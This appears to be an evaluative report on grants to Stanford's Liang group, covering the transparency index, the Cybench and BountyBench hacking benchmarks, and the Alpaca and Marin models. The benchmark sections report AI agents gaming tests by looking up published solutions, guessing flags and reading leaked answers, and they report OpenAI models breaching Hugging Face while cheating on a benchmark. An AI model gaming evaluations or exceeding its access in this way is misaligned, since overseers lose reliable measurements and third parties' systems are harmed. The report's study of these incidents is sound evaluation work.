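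Companies had much more influence on their scores in 2025 than in 2023. After seeing their first scores, they corrected or added to their answers on about 19 questions on average, and gained almost ten points. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. Part of that gap is probably because companies that refuse to write a report may also be less willing to publish information. But some questions cover facts that companies rarely publish unprompted, such as how they organise their staff, so a search is unlikely to find them.

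### Results of the three editions

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the reports | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The team | 37 | 54 (Meta) |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven by companies, six by the team | 41 | 95 (IBM) |

Amazon had the lowest score in 2023, with 12. Among the nine companies that the team scored in both 2024 and 2025, the 2024 scores ranged from 41 for Amazon to 75 for AI21 Labs. In 2025 xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14.

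In 2023 no company earned the point on 18 of the 100 questions. Six were about what went into building a model, including who had created the training data, whether it was under copyright and how much computation the training had used. Four were about the model itself, including whether the developer had tested how people could deliberately use it to do harm. The other eight were about use, such as how many people a model affected, in which countries and industries, and how people harmed by it could seek redress.

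IBM scored 95 out of 100 in 2025, so there were at most five points that no company earned. No company earned the point for disclosing how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model, which is the contamination problem that HELM's team could not resolve. Nor did any company earn the point for publishing the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its tests of its safeguards.

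The companies that disclose most do not build the largest models. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, and Writer estimated $7 million to $8 million. Wan and colleagues observe that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computation. A safety funder would worry most about those models, so the high scores go to companies whose models concern it less.

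### How much of the 2025 fall was real?

The mean score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the earlier progress on transparency had reversed. Stanford University (2025) reported the fall but noted that the criteria had changed. The list of companies had also changed. The table separates some of these effects by averaging the published scores of the same companies across editions.

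| Mean score | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in that edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Nine companies scored in 2024 and 2025 | | 55 | 49 |
| Seven of those nine, which wrote their own reports both times | | 56 | 54 |
| Six companies scored in all three editions | 36 | 54 | 43 |

The mean score fell by 17 points overall, but by six points for the nine companies in both editions. The other 11 points came from the change of companies. The five that left had averaged about 63, and the four that replaced them, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

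Some of the remaining six points may come from the missing reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025, and excluding those two companies reduces the fall to two points. Some companies' scores changed much more than the average. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35.

The questions also changed so much that the two years' scores measure somewhat different things. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Many of the questions became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in vague terms such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as asking for only the five largest data sources instead of all of them.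 It is unclear how much a company's score would have fallen if its disclosure practices had stayed the same.

The best evidence of growing secrecy is the information companies stopped disclosing. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, and it also gave figures for computation, energy and carbon emissions. In 2025 it gave none of these figures. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18 partly because the team scored an open model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. Moving from open to closed models also reduces transparency, but it differs from withholding facts about the same kind of model.

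The share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports also dropped, from 74 to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team contacted a different set of companies than in 2024, but only half of the 14 that wrote reports that year did so again.

The evidence shows that Meta, OpenAI and Mistral became less transparent and that fewer companies were willing to cooperate, but not that the industry as a whole became 17 points less transparent. Wan and colleagues describe the 2025 mean as a return to 2023 levels, but the six companies scored in all three editions still averaged seven points more than in 2023, on a harder set of questions.

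### Open and closed developers

The team calls a developer open if anyone can download the weights of its main model. In every edition, open developers scored higher on average, an open developer scored highest, and a closed one scored lowest.

In 2023 the three open developers, Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI, averaged 51, and the seven closed ones averaged 31. About two-thirds of the difference came from the upstream questions, where open developers earned 53 per cent of the points and closed ones 9 per cent. Closed developers also earned a smaller share of the points for questions about use, 43 per cent against 49, even though they can see how customers use their models.

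The gap between open and closed developers narrowed in 2024. In 2025 the five open developers averaged 50 and the eight closed ones 35, but without IBM the open average is 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the best-known open developers, averaged only 30, while Writer scored 72 with a closed model. Releasing weights lets people run and study a model, but it doesn't show what data the developer used or how it tested for risks.

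Selling to businesses may explain more of the pattern than openness does. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other companies. Those companies take on some of the risk of any model they build into their products, so they have reason to ask how its developer made it. But Amazon also sells mainly to companies and scored only 39.

### What critics object to

Within days of the first edition's release, Nathan Lambert, Stella Biderman and two others published a detailed critique on the EleutherAI blog, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. They argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They disclosed that some of them had worked on BLOOMZ, the open model on which the index team had scored Hugging Face, and that the others belonged to institutions involved in it.

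The critics wanted more credit for openness itself. By their count, only three of the 100 points in 2023 were for releasing weights and data, which lets outsiders check a developer's claims instead of trusting them. GPT-4 received half the points for training methods and half for basic facts about the model, although OpenAI had declined to describe the model's size, data or training. The critics thought researchers would give it zero. Lambert (2023) defined transparency as "openness in good faith" and thought the Stanford definition suited technology companies.

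They also objected that more than ten questions made no sense for a model released for research. Hugging Face cannot know which industries use BLOOMZ, because anyone can download it and run it privately. They found errors too. For example, the team had marked BLOOMZ as not naming the owner of its computers, although the paper linked from its documentation named the owner. The critics' own scoring gave BLOOMZ 85 instead of 53.

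In correspondence that the critics partly quoted, the Stanford team said that releasing weights helped a developer earn six points, including points for outside access and for keeping a log of changes. The critics answered that GPT-4 had earned five of those six without its weights being released. They were right about GPT-4, so the reply did little to show that the scoring rewarded openness. The team also said it would award points to any developer that stated it did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unfair to expect researchers to deny things that nobody had reason to suspect.

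The 2025 questions address some of these complaints. Developers that rented computers and could not find out how much energy they had used lost points under the old index, but the new rules give them credit for explaining this. The team now accepts that outsiders could repeat a test only if the company has published its code and prompts. Wan and colleagues credit some of the changes to conversations with companies, and thank Lambert for reviewing the new questions. But only three of the 100 questions directly reward giving outsiders the weights, the data or the training code, so openness still counts for little. A reader who cares mainly about openness will learn more from those three answers than from the total.

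Every question in the index counts for one point, so disclosing the terms of use earns the same credit as disclosing the results of risk tests. The critics added that the team had given some topics more weight by asking several questions about them, such as whether a developer describes its model's limitations, demonstrates them and has outsiders evaluate them. Different weights can change which company comes first. In 2023 Hugging Face led on the upstream questions, Meta on the model questions and OpenAI on the downstream ones. Meta came first overall with 54 points to Hugging Face's 53, but if each upstream question had counted double, Hugging Face would have led by 74 to 68. The lowest three companies would have kept their places, so the index is better at separating secretive companies from forthcoming ones than at ranking companies with similar scores.

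Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged from the start that indexes can be subjective and can oversimplify. They chose yes-or-no scoring to leave researchers less room for judgement. They also published the score and the reasons for every question, so anyone who prefers other weights can recalculate the results.

A company can be transparent about doing something dangerous. The critics compared a long document on a model's possible harms to a gun seller's pamphlet about firearm injuries, which may be good practice but does not make the seller more transparent. For a safety funder, the more serious problem is that a high score may reassure people about a company whose models are unsafe. A developer earns a point for publishing the level of risk at which it would stop a release, however high that level is.

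The Stanford team wrote in 2023 that transparency does not amount to responsibility and that companies can game it. It defends the index on the grounds that outsiders can't hold a company to account for practices they don't know about. That is a good argument for collecting the information, but not for treating the total score as a measure of safety. The ranking is less informative about safety than one finding from 2025, that only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and published the results at the same time.

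### Who paid for the index

Open Philanthropy is not known to have funded the index. None of the five grants to Liang's work mentions it, and the 2025 paper names no outside funder. The November 2021 research grant was still running when the first two editions came out, so it could have paid for some of Liang's time on them, though there is no evidence that it did.

The 2025 paper discloses the authors' ties to the industry. CRFM and its parent institute have partnerships with Google and IBM, both of which the team scored. IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. Liang consulted for Microsoft until May 2023 and is a co-founder of Together AI. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores. The authors state that the institutional partnerships did not affect the results. The team publishes the reports and the reasons for each score, so readers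 can check IBM's score, which is a better safeguard than the authors' assurance.

### Effects on companies and on the law

The clearest effect is on what companies publish. The 14 reports from 2024 included new information, such as how much computation some developers had used. AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha got about half of their points from information they had not previously published. The index also prompted some companies to say how they protect their models' weights from theft. A separate study by Klyman, Bommasani and others of companies' voluntary promises to the White House found that 11 of 16 had published nothing on this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 had published something. The two groups differ, so the comparison is rough.

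The index mainly influences companies that agree to take part, and it may produce tidy paperwork as well as useful facts. IBM wrote almost every answer in the format of the team's sample answers. Google declined to disclose information on 30 questions, saying for instance that details of its computing could help competitors and people who wanted to copy its models. Anthropic called the information proprietary on 27 questions. Such companies evidently think disclosure would hurt them more than a low score does.

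The index's effect on legislation is harder to establish. Wan and colleagues state that the 2023 index was "incorporated into" the European Union's AI Act and a transparency bill in the US Congress, but cite no evidence. The Act does require developers to publish a summary of their training data, a subject on which companies have scored badly in every edition of the index. But many others had called for the same requirement, so the overlap doesn't show that the index influenced the Act.

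The involvement of the group's members in policymaking is better documented. Bommasani was one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the code of practice explaining how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. The code only encourages companies to consider making their documents public. Bommasani and Liang also helped advise California by co-writing *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The state passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act the same year, but their role does not show that the index shaped any clause of the law.

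The law has also influenced the index. The team aligned its 2025 questions on training data with the template the EU had issued for companies' summaries, and based a new question on whistleblowers partly on existing regulations. Similarities between the current questions and European rules are therefore poor evidence that the index came first. The team expects the required summaries to raise scores in later editions, and any such increase would be due mainly to the Act.

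## Benchmarks for AI agents in cybersecurity

In 2024, Open Philanthropy awarded Liang nearly $3 million for a test of how well AI agents can hack. The award came from a request for proposals, opened in November 2023, that offered between $300,000 and $3 million per project. Liang's award was about 12 per cent of the $25 million that Open Philanthropy spent through the request. His group has since published two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, of how well AI agents attack and repair software.

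### What an agent test measures

An agent works in a loop in which a model chooses an action, such as running a command on a computer, and a program carries it out and reports the result. A question-and-answer test can establish that a model knows what a certain kind of security flaw is, while an agent test measures whether the model can break into a working system that contains one. Breaking in requires deciding where to look, noticing when a step has failed and combining several small discoveries, which a model may be unable to do even if it knows all the relevant facts. Open Philanthropy gave the example of identity theft, where a chatbot can try to advise a thief but a capable agent could carry out the theft.

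Open Philanthropy wanted tasks that resemble professional work, so that a high score would indicate ability outside the test. It wanted the hardest tasks to take a human expert at least a few hours. It also wanted scores to rise gradually as models improved, but admitted that it did not know how to guarantee this, since scores on several earlier benchmarks had risen from under 10 to over 50 per cent very quickly.

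### Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions held between 2022 and 2024, in which teams of security specialists break into deliberately flawed systems to find a secret string of text, the flag. An agent solves a task by producing the correct string, which makes scoring simple. The competitions were at professional level, whereas earlier public collections used contests for school and university students. The Stanford team also wrote a working solution for every task, because many published challenges are broken or unsolvable.

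Cybench rates the difficulty of each task by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Most contests instead award points that the organisers set beforehand by judgement. First solve times are based on human performance, but the fastest team in a contest is much better than a typical professional, and times from different contests are hard to compare.

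The team expected models to fail most tasks, so it broke each task into subtasks. Each subtask is a question with a checkable answer, such as which file contains the flaw, and the last always asks for the flag. In one task with five subtasks, GPT-4o answered four correctly, including the last, for a subtask score of 4/5. Its "subtask-guided" score was 1, because that measure counts only the final answer. Separate runs without the questions gave the "unguided" score, which companies and governments usually quote.

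The table gives the first results, from 2024, when each model had one attempt at each task and at most 15 actions in an unguided run.

| Model | Solved unguided | Longest first solve time among those | Subtask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 11 minutes | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 11 minutes | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 11 minutes | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 11 minutes | 46.8% |
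| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 9 minutes | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 9 minutes | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 9 minutes | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 9 minutes | 8.2% |

In unguided runs, the best model solved seven tasks and the worst solved two. Subtask scores separated the models much better. OpenAI's o1-preview solved three fewer tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but got further into the ones it failed.

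First solve time predicted the results well. Of the tasks that had taken people 11 minutes or less, 73 per cent were solved by at least one model, and no model working unguided solved a task that had taken people longer. The hardest task had taken people 136 times as long. Models failed it even when the subtasks guided them to the right method, which suggests that they lacked the insights to solve it and didn't just need help getting started.

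The agent program built around a model also affected its Cybench score. In runs with three attempts per task, a more flexible way of using the terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5 to 20.0 per cent and lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5 to 10.0 per cent. A Cybench score therefore measures the model and its program together, much as a HELM score measures a model with a particular prompt.

### BountyBench

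*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses real software instead of competition puzzles. It covers 25 open-source systems with 40 flaws that outsiders had reported in return for payments known as bug bounties. The payments ranged from $10 to $30,485, so each task has a dollar value set by the software's owners or a bounty programme.

Each flaw is used for three tasks. In Detect, the agent gets the software and must find a flaw without being told where it is. In Exploit, the agent gets a description of the flaw and must show that an attack on it works. In Patch, the agent must repair the flaw. A patch passes if the known attack fails and the software still works.

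The Detect task is the hardest to grade, because an agent might attack in a way the testers did not anticipate. The team therefore runs the agent's attack on the current software and on copies that each have one known flaw repaired. If the attack succeeds on the current version and fails on a repaired copy, the agent must have used that flaw. An agent gets no credit for finding a previously unreported flaw unless its attack does visible damage, such as taking the server down.

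The team tested three commercial coding agents and five simple agents of its own, with up to three attempts per task.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3 (OpenAI) | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini (OpenAI) | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Stanford agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
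| Stanford agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Stanford agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Stanford agent with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Stanford agent with o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

The best agent found five of the 40 flaws, worth $3,720 in bounties, for $123 in model fees, but missed the one worth $30,485. The headline totals, $9,700 for Detect tasks and $69,508 for Patch tasks, add up the results of all eight agents, so they count the same bounty several times. Software owners disclosed most of the detected bounties, $7,920 worth, after the models' training data ended, so the agents could not have remembered them.

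The commercial agents' scores, which are much higher for defence than for attack, overstate how well they would defend real systems. The Patch task tells an agent what the flaw is, whereas a real defender has to find it first, which these agents rarely could. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a patch may pass their checks while breaking something else or leaving part of the flaw open. Some of the gap between attack and defence may come from tools designed for writing code, and some from refusals. OpenAI's o3 declined to continue in 14.1 per cent of cases inside the company's own product, compared with 0.37 per cent inside the Stanford agent.

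BountyBench lets testers vary how much they tell the agent about a flaw, which is meant to delay saturation. They can give it nothing, the general category of the flaw, the category and the title of the original report, or the whole report. Giving only the category nearly doubled the value of the flaws found, to $18,705, compared with giving nothing. As models improve, testers can make the same 40 flaws a harder test by giving less information.

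### Which grant paid

*Cybench* and *BountyBench* both thank Open Philanthropy "for providing funding for this work", but neither identifies a grant. *Cybench* came out in August 2024, only a month after the award, so most of the work must have been done before then. Liang's 2021 research grant was still running and could have paid for some of it. However, Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a 2025 call for further proposals, counts *Cybench* among the benchmarks funded through the 2023 request, and the July 2024 award is the only one to Liang known to have come from that request. *BountyBench* appeared ten months after the award, when the 2021 grant's three years were over, so its link to the 2024 award is stronger still. The funder has not published how it divided the money between the two benchmarks.

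### From safety tests to a perfect score

The British and American AI safety institutes quickly adopted Cybench, using it in their joint test of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in November 2024, and again for OpenAI's o1. According to Zhang and colleagues, it was the only open-source cybersecurity benchmark that the two institutes used. By 2025 Anthropic was also reporting Cybench results in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests.

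Scores then rose rapidly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's successor to its AI Safety Institute, published a comparison in December 2025. Anthropic's results come from *Section 3*, an online summary of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026.

| Model | Tester | Cybench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Stanford, 2024 | 17.5% |
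| DeepSeek R1 | CAISI | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | CAISI | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | CAISI | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 100% |

The scores in the table are not strictly comparable, because the testers used different programs and limits, and Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 tasks on Mythos Preview. Even so, the best score rose from 17.5 per cent in August 2024 to 100 per cent with the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A year before that release, Coefficient Giving had cited Cybench as an example of a challenging benchmark.

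Cybench still separates weaker models but no longer separates the strongest ones. LLM Stats' *CyBench* lists xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking at 39.0 per cent. Anthropic considers the benchmark too uninformative about its best models, and *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* quotes the company's statement about Opus 4.6 that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". According to Anthropic, a card for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, highlights newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 nor CAISI's published comparisons list BountyBench.

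A perfect score left a lot unmeasured. By May 2026 CAISI (2026) was using its own test of 285 difficult competition tasks, on which Opus 4.6 scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 71. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked similar on nearly saturated benchmarks in April 2026, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks.

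Some of the rise in scores may not reflect skill. Cybench's tasks come from past contests, so many have solutions online. CAISI searched its test records and found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task by looking up a published solution, and one in which o3 did. In another case, agents found an answer accidentally left in a configuration file. Every model also tried to guess a flag at least once, but none succeeded.

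Those numbers are small, but a later study found much more cheating on a different set-up. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked each run. Models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. He also points out that Anthropic reported Opus 4.6's near-perfect Cybench result without an audit for cheating. The result may still be right, but nobody outside the company can say how much of it came from solving the tasks.

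### Did publishing the benchmarks help attackers?

The Stanford team published the tasks, agent code and experiment records. Other researchers working on hacking agents had withheld such details. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent is "dual-use", meaning that both attackers and defenders can use it, and that releasing it might speed up the development of stronger hacking agents.

The group defends releasing its agent on several grounds. Companies already hire specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, using free automated tools that criminals can also download. Most people in the field think the benefits of these tools far outweigh the harm, and the group sees its agent as another such tool. It argues that the release added little risk because others had already published similar code. Regulators were also considering rules for AI with little evidence about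 what agents could do, and other scientists need to be able to reproduce the results to check them.

The comparison with existing tools is the weakest argument. The Stanford group expected that agents might soon far outclass those tools, in which case the comparison would fail when it mattered most. The argument about added risk has held up better. The Stanford agent was a simple loop that let the models of 2024 solve tasks of up to 11 minutes, and commercial products soon overtook it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes competition tasks that novices and many technical users could not solve in eight hours with a chatbot from August 2025. People with no security training can now solve all of them using agents that anyone can install, so an attacker in 2026 would have no reason to use Stanford's code.

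BountyBench raises a narrower concern because it puts anyone still running an old version of the software at slightly greater risk. The vulnerabilities it uses were already public, but the original reports were often vague or incomplete, and the team spent up to tens of hours on a single task, partly to turn a report into a working attack. The team also published patches, and argues that testing agents on patching favours defenders.

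AI safety researchers had a different worry, that good measurements would help developers build more capable agents. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the 2023 request, thought the request would bring superhuman AI somewhat closer but that the benefits were greater. To check that most informed people would not want to stop it, she wrote to 47 senior people working on catastrophic risks from AI, and reported the results in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (Cotra 2023). Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. More than a third felt torn. Cotra chose whom to ask, though she tried to include different schools of thought. The survey concerned benchmarks in general and took place months before Liang's award.

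Nobody has shown that Cybench made any model better at hacking. The clearest harm from publishing the tasks was to the test itself, because models could look up the answers and developers could train on them, knowingly or not. In 2025 Coefficient Giving asked applicants to keep a representative set of test tasks private. But the institutes and companies could not have adopted Cybench so easily if Stanford had kept it private.

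### Was it worth nearly $3 million?

Models would probably soon have saturated any test of hacking ability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models beat that trend. AISI has also built simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a whole attack, in one case 32 steps long. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest network so far. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on tests "intended to be challenging for years" that models saturate in months.

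For about a year and a half, Cybench gave governments and companies one public scale on which to compare models, and its results showed a very fast rise in a skill that matters for safety. That is close to what Open Philanthropy had asked for. Private tests at AISI and elsewhere could have shown the same rise, but only to their owners. The grant money also paid for a second benchmark that can be made harder, and it gave many students experience in this kind of work, since Cybench alone has 27 authors.

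Cybench did worse on the funder's more ambitious aim of showing whether catastrophic harm was close. Coefficient Giving acknowledged in 2025 that the benchmark measures only a precursor to the ability to cause such harm and does not test, for example, whether a model can discover important unknown flaws in real systems. BountyBench's Detect task comes closer to testing this, but it uses well-known open-source projects and mostly modest bounties. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a newer commercial test, gives models real systems without planted flaws or hints about where to look.

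In July 2026, OpenAI's models used at least three previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that this level of skill was unsurprising because expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already pointed to it.

In Cotra's survey, Nate Soares of MIRI had said he thought evaluations might give false reassurance, and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do once they showed a dangerous ability. Anthropic's safety policy, for instance, had no formal threshold for cyber risk when Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on Cybench, so the score did not oblige the company to do anything. Open Philanthropy got a good measurement at a fair price for its $3 million, but a harder benchmark would not have supplied a rule for how to respond to the results.

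## The open models the group built and released

Liang's group tests other people's models and has also built its own and released them for free. The best known is Alpaca, a small model from March 2023 that cost less than $600 to make. The largest project is Marin, whose team trains models in public and finished its biggest training run in November 2026.

### Alpaca

In early 2023, academics had few good models to study that could follow instructions. The strongest were closed, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. Meta had just made LLaMA available to researchers, but LLaMA was trained only to continue a text, not to carry out requests. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) supplied the missing training by having OpenAI's model write the lessons. They worked in three steps:

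1. They started with 175 requests and answers that people had written for an earlier project called self-instruct.
2. They showed text-davinci-003 some of these as examples and asked it for more. It produced 52,000 different requests with answers, for less than $500 in OpenAI fees.
3. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on the 52,000 pairs. This took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, which would cost less than $100 from most cloud companies.

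The $600 excludes the far larger sums that Meta and OpenAI had spent on the two models Alpaca depended on. Alpaca showed that anyone who could use both models could cheaply take the last step, turning a model that continues text into one that follows instructions.

The five student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The sample was too small to rule out a real difference, since Alpaca's true win rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 58 per cent. The judges had also built Alpaca themselves, and they tested only single requests, not conversations. Alpaca had picked up the style of text-davinci-003, so its mistakes were well written. It gave Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

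Taori and colleagues published the 52,000 examples and their training recipe, and said they had asked Meta for guidance on releasing the model's weights. They allowed only academic use because LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, OpenAI's terms banned using its outputs to build competing models, and the team had not designed adequate safety measures.

They also put a public demo of Alpaca online. It used an OpenAI filter to block harmful content and a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words) that let others detect Alpaca's text with some probability. The team soon took the demo down because of hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". The data and the recipe stayed public, and Taori and colleagues had acknowledged that people who trained their own copies could avoid both safeguards.

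Alpaca came out in the same few days that hobbyists got LLaMA running on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny, cheap computer. The programmer Simon Willison recorded this in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, and saw it as the moment when language models began to run outside data centres, as image generators had with Stable Diffusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought few people realised how much it mattered that Stanford had cheaply turned a closed model's outputs into a model of its own, since a company that sells access to its model also sells the material for imitating it. Users debated his view in a LessWrong discussion of *Alpaca*.

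### Levanter

The group had already trained several models with other people's software, including the GPT-2 copies from its Mistral project and BioMedLM, a model for biomedical text. In June 2023, Hall, Zhou and Liang released their own training software, *Levanter*. They wanted readable code that worked on very large models and gave exactly the same result every time.

Repeating a training run exactly is hard because long runs often stop when a machine fails or a cloud company takes back computers it had rented out cheaply. If the restarted run reads the data in a different order or draws different random numbers, it produces a different model. Levanter keeps both the same, so identical settings give an identical model even after interruptions. A researcher who changes one setting can then be confident that the change caused any difference in the result.

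Hall and colleagues also tried to prevent a common kind of silent bug. Suppose a program compares 128 predictions with 128 right answers, but stores the predictions as a table with one column and the answers as a plain list. The software may then compare every prediction with every answer and average 16,384 differences instead of 128. It reports no error, but the model trains badly. In their library Haliax, the programmer names each dimension of a table, and the software matches dimensions by name. Selsam, Liang and Dill had used formal proofs to try to prevent silent bugs in 2017. Naming dimensions guards against far fewer mistakes than formal proofs do, but takes almost no effort.

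### Open weights and full openness

Companies often call a model "open" when they have published only its weights. The team behind Marin, the group's project to train models in public, is stricter. It defines an open-weight model as one that anyone can download without a restrictive licence, and an "open source" model as one that also comes with its training code and data. Here, "fully open" means open source in Marin's sense, with the record of the model's development included.

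| Degree | What outsiders get | What they can do with it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Answers, through the company's service | Test its behaviour | Claude |
| Open-weight | The trained parameters | Run it, adapt it, study its insides | Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma |
| Fully open | Also the data, code and record of development | Check what it learned from, and train it again | OLMo, Pythia, Marin |

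There is no sharp line between degrees of openness. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, uses Nvidia's Nemotron models as his example of the middle ground, because Nvidia has published much but not all of their training data. Most well-known releases are less open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

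Alpaca is hard to classify in the table. Anyone could repeat its final training step, but it was built on a model with a non-commercial licence and trained on text generated by a closed model. Marin's team set out to avoid both problems.

### Marin's first two models

Liang and David Hall, the engineer who led Levanter, started Marin at Stanford in 2024. The team calls it an "open lab". Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, describe the aim as opening the whole scientific process behind a model, including the experiments, settings and logs. The team publishes these during training, so outsiders can watch a run succeed or fail.

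The first goal was to match Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B. Marin 8B, released in May 2025, was trained on 12.7 trillion tokens. The team started with the best recipe available and changed the data and settings during training, a method it called the "Tootsie Roll" process. Marin's retrospective on the run also lists mistakes, such as using Llama 2's settings instead of the intended Llama 3 settings for part of the network.

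Marin 32B followed later that year. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), which Marin's team wrote, one engineer kept the run going through the summer while mostly working on other things. After about 70,000 training steps, the model's loss began to jump. The team tried limiting the size of each update, rebuilding the training software's internal records and changing the training algorithm, but no fix lasted. They then changed the part of the network that compares each word with the others to decide which ones matter, so that it rescales the numbers before each comparison to keep them from growing very large. The jumps stopped, and the model recovered after about 10 billion more tokens.

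The table gives each model's average over 19 standard tests. Some of the tests differ between the two size groups, so averages can't be compared across groups.

| Model | Openness | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| **About 8 billion parameters** | | |
| Marin 8B | Fully open | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | Open-weight | 65.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | Fully open | 64.9 |
| **12 to 32 billion parameters** | | |
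| Nemotron Nano 12B v2 (Nvidia) | Open-weight | 68.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (Alibaba) | Open-weight | 68.1 |
| Marin 32B | Fully open | 65.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | Open-weight | 65.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B (Allen Institute for AI) | Fully open | 63.2 |

Marin 8B beat Llama on 14 of the 19 tests and tied on two. Marin 32B was the best fully open model of its size when it came out, though OLMo 3 matched it overall a month later and was clearly better at maths and coding. Marin 32B was weakest at maths, scoring 15.3 per cent on a test of competition problems, against 68.3 for Nvidia's much smaller model. That test accounts for most of the gap between their average scores.

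Many training collections contain the test questions, which makes these scores less reliable, as HELM's team had worried. Marin's team says this affects the 8B model's results, and Llama's too. Near the end of training, the 32B model scored about 22 points below its weakest rival on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The team found that GSM8K's test questions had slipped into the training data. This would normally raise the score, but the copies lacked the calculator marks that appear in the standard version, and the model did badly on questions that included them. The team cleaned the data and repeated the last stage of training, and the score rose from 54.7 to 69.1 per cent. Someone who had only the model's weights would have had little chance of finding the cause.

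The team now searches for such leaks before training. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team's software combines 152 open datasets and removes any document that shares 13 consecutive words with a benchmark's answers. A reworded question would still get through. The list of sources and the code are public, so others can look for what the filter misses.

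### Marin in 2026

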